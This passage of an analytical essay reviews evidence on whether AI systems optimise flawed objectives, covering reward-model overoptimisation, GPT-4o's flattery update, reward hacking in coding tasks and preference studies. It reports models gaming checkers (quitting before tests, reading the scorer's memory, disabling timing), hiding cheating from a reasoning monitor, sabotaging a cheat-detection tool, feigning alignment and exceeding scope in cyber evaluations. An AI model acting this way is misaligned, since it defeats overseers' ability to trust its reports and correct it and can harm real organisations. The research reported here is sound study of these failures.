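Between λ = 10 and λ = 20, average V hardly changes, although the worthless plan becomes about 60 times as likely. Even a developer who tracked V closely would get little warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar rise and decay in rubric-trained models tested on tasks unlike those in their training.

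Goldilocks' Law gives modest support to the case for weakening the maximiser. It guarantees some gain but no minimum amount, and it applies to at least one suitable U, not to every U that designers might produce. It also doesn't specify the right amount of pressure, which depends on V.

### The assumption that matters most

How seriously to take the lower bound depends most on whether values are independent across outcomes. Letting people update the objective would also remove the factor of a million, but only if the machine keeps accepting updates. Limiting the machine's knowledge would reduce the danger but make the machine less useful. Independence, by contrast, is an empirical question, because experiments can investigate whether people's values generalise from one situation to another.

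Researchers could use a simulated power grid in which they can compute V exactly. They would create many versions of the grid that differ in what an AI can bring about, train U on human-style comparisons, and only then draw the version that the AI will face. A strong planner would maximise U in that version. The researchers would measure how many comparisons it takes to keep average V above the safety threshold as the number of possible versions grows from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand.

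If outcomes in different versions are effectively independent, the number of comparisons should grow in proportion to the number of versions, as the theorem implies. If the number of comparisons levels off, U is generalising and designers don't need a separate plan for each contingency. The researchers should repeat the test with stronger planners, since a weak search can miss errors that a stronger one finds.

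## What trained systems have shown

Theorems about imperfect utility functions establish what hard optimisation can do to the things people value. Experiments are needed to find out how soon the damage starts in practice and how bad it gets, and most of them use language models. The optimiser is usually the training procedure, or a program that picks the best of many drafts, and its target is a high score from a reward model or an automatic test. The evidence is much more mixed on the separate question of whether a finished model maximises a utility function of its own.

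### Optimising a reward model too hard

The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as V. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this "gold" model's choices between responses. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

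The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, α measures how quickly the early gains come, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. For reinforcement learning the curve was d × (α − β × ln d). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, numbers picked only for illustration, it gives:

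| Drafts compared (N) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000 and found its prediction accurate. This is good evidence for the curve's shape up to that point. The formula implies that the gold score eventually falls without limit, but this is an extrapolation.

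If the reward model's errors had been independent and normally distributed, they would only have slowed the rise in the gold score. The researchers therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches responses unlike those the reward model learned from. β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, so larger ones were safer to optimise against. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the point at which the gold score peaked, although one might have expected a more capable model to exploit the errors sooner.

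Two of the results concern ways to limit optimisation. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it. The penalty in this experiment therefore only stopped optimisation sooner, though the researchers warn that the result may depend on their settings. According to the formula, training a fresh reward model k times along the way should add β × d × ln(k) to the final score. Because this gain is logarithmic, each extra round should add less than the one before, which fits the later results of Wolf and colleagues.

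*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve as in reinforcement learning for methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the truth. The problem therefore remains even when the pipeline has no explicit U.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues returned to the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. They had predicted that this peak would vary with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this law accounted for 99% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57% for a straight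 line in the number of comparisons.

When the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the prediction still accounted for about 95% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, however, the plain logarithm fitted just as well. The exact form of the law is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply.

Both experiments treat one network, the gold model, as the truth when evaluating another, the proxy. This probably makes the results look better than they would with people. An error that the two models share doesn't show up, so if both score flattery highly, more flattery counts as an improvement. Aouad and colleagues also use the gold score to choose the best N, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

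Still, these results are the best support for weakening the maximiser, because moderate optimisation worked better than either none or a great deal. They give less support to the view that a slightly wrong U ruins everything. Over the range measured so far, outcomes worsen gradually as optimisation increases, and better reward models delay the decline.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

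OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, it said, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This is the wrong-weights error in a commercial product. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.74. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever approval has more than 30% of the weight, even if nobody wants flattery.

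OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both given good results before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and released it anyway. The trial was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether users liked the model, which was nearly the same as the faulty proxy.

The episode shows that ordinary training is enough to make a proxy fail in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. It also supports Grace's suggestion to compare how fast people correct errors with how fast AI gains influence. The correction took days, and the model did nothing to prevent it.

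That error was easy to see, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a related one that is harder to notice. The study offered 20 models a choice of two questions and had them answer the one they picked. Every model avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, picking such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A user who sees only the answers would not know that the model had avoided anything.

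### Cheating on coding tasks

Developers train coding models largely on problems that a program can check, so the checker takes the place of U. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that one of its reasoning models had learned during training to make programs quit before the tests ran, which the checker recorded as a pass. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning. A second model that monitored this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. OpenAI also tried using the monitor as another proxy in training, penalising the model for thinking about cheating. The model went on cheating but wrote about it less openly, which made the cheating harder for the monitor to detect.

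METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 a few months later. On one set of research-engineering tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs. On a broader set, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087. One likely reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. In one run, o3 was asked to write a faster program. Instead, it searched the scoring program's memory, found the correct answer already computed there and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing.

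METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of cheating was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. The model could identify what users wanted but did something else. This supports the pessimists' point that a machine can understand V without pursuing it.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways of cheating on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do badly on safety tests that didn't reward cheating. It cooperated with malicious characters, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to help with the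 code for their study, in 12% of cases it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating.

Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Changing the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on nearly every task.

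This last result is the most informative about the standard model. Both versions had the same checker and the same tricks, so a system that had simply come to maximise its score should have turned out much the same either way. It seems more likely that the model took its own cheating as evidence of what sort of character it was, and that permission to cheat removed the implication. This fits the picture of a trained model as a character or a collection of habits better than that of a maximiser. But it also means that a flaw in a coding test can change a model's conduct in areas unrelated to code, which isn't very reassuring. It is less clear how often this happens by accident, since the researchers had taught the model the tricks beforehand.

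By 2026, unintended behaviour in tests had affected people outside the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

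In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

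In the four earlier cases, much of the error may have been factual. A model that believes its targets are simulated can attack them without disregarding real victims. The institute's result, which occurred in more than one run in five, is harder to explain away. It resembles the attribute model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a system that pursues a narrow goal uses up whatever the goal leaves out. But people had given the model its goal in these runs, and nothing in the results shows that the model sought the data for any purpose of its own.

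### What a reward hack reveals about goals

A reward hack in a coding task is strong evidence that a powerful search exploits errors in U. It is much weaker evidence that the trained network carries out such a search itself, as a small version of the paperclip maximiser would, mainly because the hack doesn't show which part of the system did the maximising. Training is also a search for a high score, and it strengthens any trick that passes the tests, whether the resulting network has a goal or only a habit of making tests pass.

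The hack is also narrower in scope, since a checker scores one task and the hack ends when the task does. Yudkowsky's argument assumes a machine that has long-term goals for the state of the world and compares plans for changing it. A model can quit a program early without either. The hack also shows none of the behaviour that makes maximisers dangerous, such as gathering resources for later use or protecting the goal from change.

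Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a maximiser with goals in the wider world, and that such a model would cheat on 90% of the tasks where it could, while a model that was a bundle of trained habits would cheat on 60%. Seeing the model cheat on one task multiplies the odds that it is a maximiser by 1.5, which raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. Further cheating of the same kind adds little, because each hypothesis would explain it in the same way as the first case.

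Suppose instead that the model gives up points on its task to gain influence that lasts beyond it, and that half of such maximisers would do this in a given test but only 2% of habit-driven models would. That observation multiplies the odds that the model is a maximiser by 25, which raises the probability to about 74%. The hack may even be evidence against the model being a maximiser, because a maximiser with long-range plans has a reason not to cheat where people are likely to catch it and retrain it.

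The spread of misbehaviour in Anthropic's study is better evidence than a hack alone, because the sabotage was aimed at the people who oversee the model. But the sabotage occurred in only 12% of attempts in one setting, and changing the wording removed most of the wider misbehaviour.

### Whether models have utility functions

A more direct approach is to ask models what they prefer and check whether the answers fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose A or B. They put each pair in both orders and fitted the formula

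P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the gap between two averages equals the combined spread, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. Random choices would produce a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models' preferences between gambles also came closer to expected utility. A simple readout of the models' internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, so these correspond to something inside the network. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

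The models had some values that nobody had chosen. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to future changes in their values, as instrumental convergence would predict, but they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. The researchers say their results don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

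This is the strongest evidence that something like U arises without anyone building it in. It supports Grace's claim that there is a force towards coherence. How much it shows depends on whether the utilities are real and stable, and whether they affect what models do.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single token (one unit of text), its rule for picking that token is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, with a utility for each option. A utility function therefore always exists for any one menu of options, much as Shah found one for every policy. The more informative test is whether the same utilities hold when the menu changes. The paper finds that models are coherent about the economic content of their choices but sensitive to an option's position and to what else is on the menu, both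 of which a proper utility maximiser would ignore.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models on survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. The paper also reports that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when models are allowed to say they are indifferent.

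The order of the options is a less serious problem than the forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. Forcing a choice can turn a weak preference into a strict ranking, and it can't detect the incomplete preferences that Thornley describes, since the model has no way to express them.

A large exchange rate between lives in two countries can reflect a strong bias between nationalities or just a weak response to the number of lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility as a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. If a is 0.2 and the combined spread is 1, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a utility gap of 0.46, so the model would favour one country in about 68% of comparisons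 between equal numbers of lives. If a were 1, the same exchange rate would mean favouring it in about 99%.

Wang and colleagues answer part of the criticism by making models carry out the tasks they picked. After correcting for large position biases in several models, they still found that preferences became stronger and more coherent with capability, across models from ten providers. So coherence doesn't seem to be an artefact of hypothetical questions. Some of the preferences are hard to trace to training. Models chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Nearly all of them most preferred questions that invited the kind of thing they write without direction. But these are preferences about what to do next, which are much narrower than a ranking of possible worlds.

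### Whether preferences drive behaviour

A model that chooses actions to maximise its utility function should work harder when good work is rewarded with something it values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Three language models compared the two pieces without knowing which prompt had produced each.

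| What the prompts differed in | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding something harmful against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 pairs, is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Offering the models an outcome they claimed to favour also produced no better work than offering nothing, although the second row shows that they were capable of better. So the models weren't already doing their best for both high- and low-ranked outcomes, as a maximiser might because even the low-ranked outcome was often the saving of lives.

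In the last row, however, the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences mentioned in a prompt can affect effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) likewise found that how long models persist at a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives it. Models seem to have some values that affect their behaviour, perhaps especially the aversions that developers train into them, but rankings from forced choices are a poor guide to which values do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in economic games, where models took more for themselves than their answers to direct questions had predicted and often left the shared environment in a worse state.

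At least for present systems, these results support the fourth view, that advanced AI will not have the structure of the standard model. The models have something like a U, but it isn't firmly connected to the step that selects actions. A system whose stated and actual preferences differ could still be maximising something that nobody has asked it about. The null result from Zhou and Ackerman counts against the particular utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured.

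### Failures that serve no goal

Another way to look for a maximiser is to study how models fail. A machine that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors accordingly:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers call the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rather than bias, "error-incoherence". An archer whose arrows all land three centimetres to the left has only bias, while one whose arrows land three centimetres to the left or right at random has only variance. The researchers measured error-incoherence by giving models the same problem at least 30 times, on science questions, general knowledge, coding tasks and questions about safety.

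The share of variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, though the two kinds of attempt had similar accuracy. The effect of model size was less clear. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

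In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If large models follow this pattern, the maximiser is the difficult part of the standard model to produce, and future failures should look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal.

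This evidence is limited because, as Hägele and colleagues note, their tasks had no meaningful gap between the training objective and what people intended. A science question has a right answer, and training rewards that answer. U was therefore very close to V, so the experiment couldn't have found much of the error that worries the pessimists. Where the objective is wrong, the researchers expect that error to make up most of what remains as the other kinds shrink.

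Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging several attempts divides variance by the number of attempts and leaves bias unchanged. Suppose variance contributes 8 units of error and bias contributes 2, so variance makes up 80% of the total. If a company averages 32 attempts, variance falls to 0.25 and its share to 11%, so most of the remaining error is consistent. Averaging doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, but developers have strong commercial reasons to find other checks that make agents more reliable.

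The paper also argues that only a vanishingly small share of possible systems act as optimisers, so nobody should expect one without considerable effort. This argument has the same weakness as the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad criticised. Developers don't pick systems at random, and reinforcement learning is an effort to produce systems that reach goals.

*Utility Engineering* examines short answers about which outcome is better, while *The Hot Mess of AI* examines whether long stretches of work reach the same result. Their findings can both hold, because a model can be consistent in its short answers and erratic in long work. The danger that Yudkowsky describes requires consistency in both, along with a U that is wrong in a way that matters. The frontier models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025, so its findings on long tasks may already be out of date.

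### Why evaluators think the risk is low

Companies have to judge this evidence when they decide what to deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to 15 July, argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

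Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for no redactions.

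This judgement fits the rest of the evidence. Limited capability gives no reason for confidence in stronger systems. METR would have had such a reason if it had found that training reliably brings U close to V, or that models have nothing like a U to get wrong. Relying on limited capability is like saying, in the railway junction example, that the trains are safe because the machine can't yet reach the switch setting it overrates.

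That reason may not hold for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how far the same models could automate AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July.
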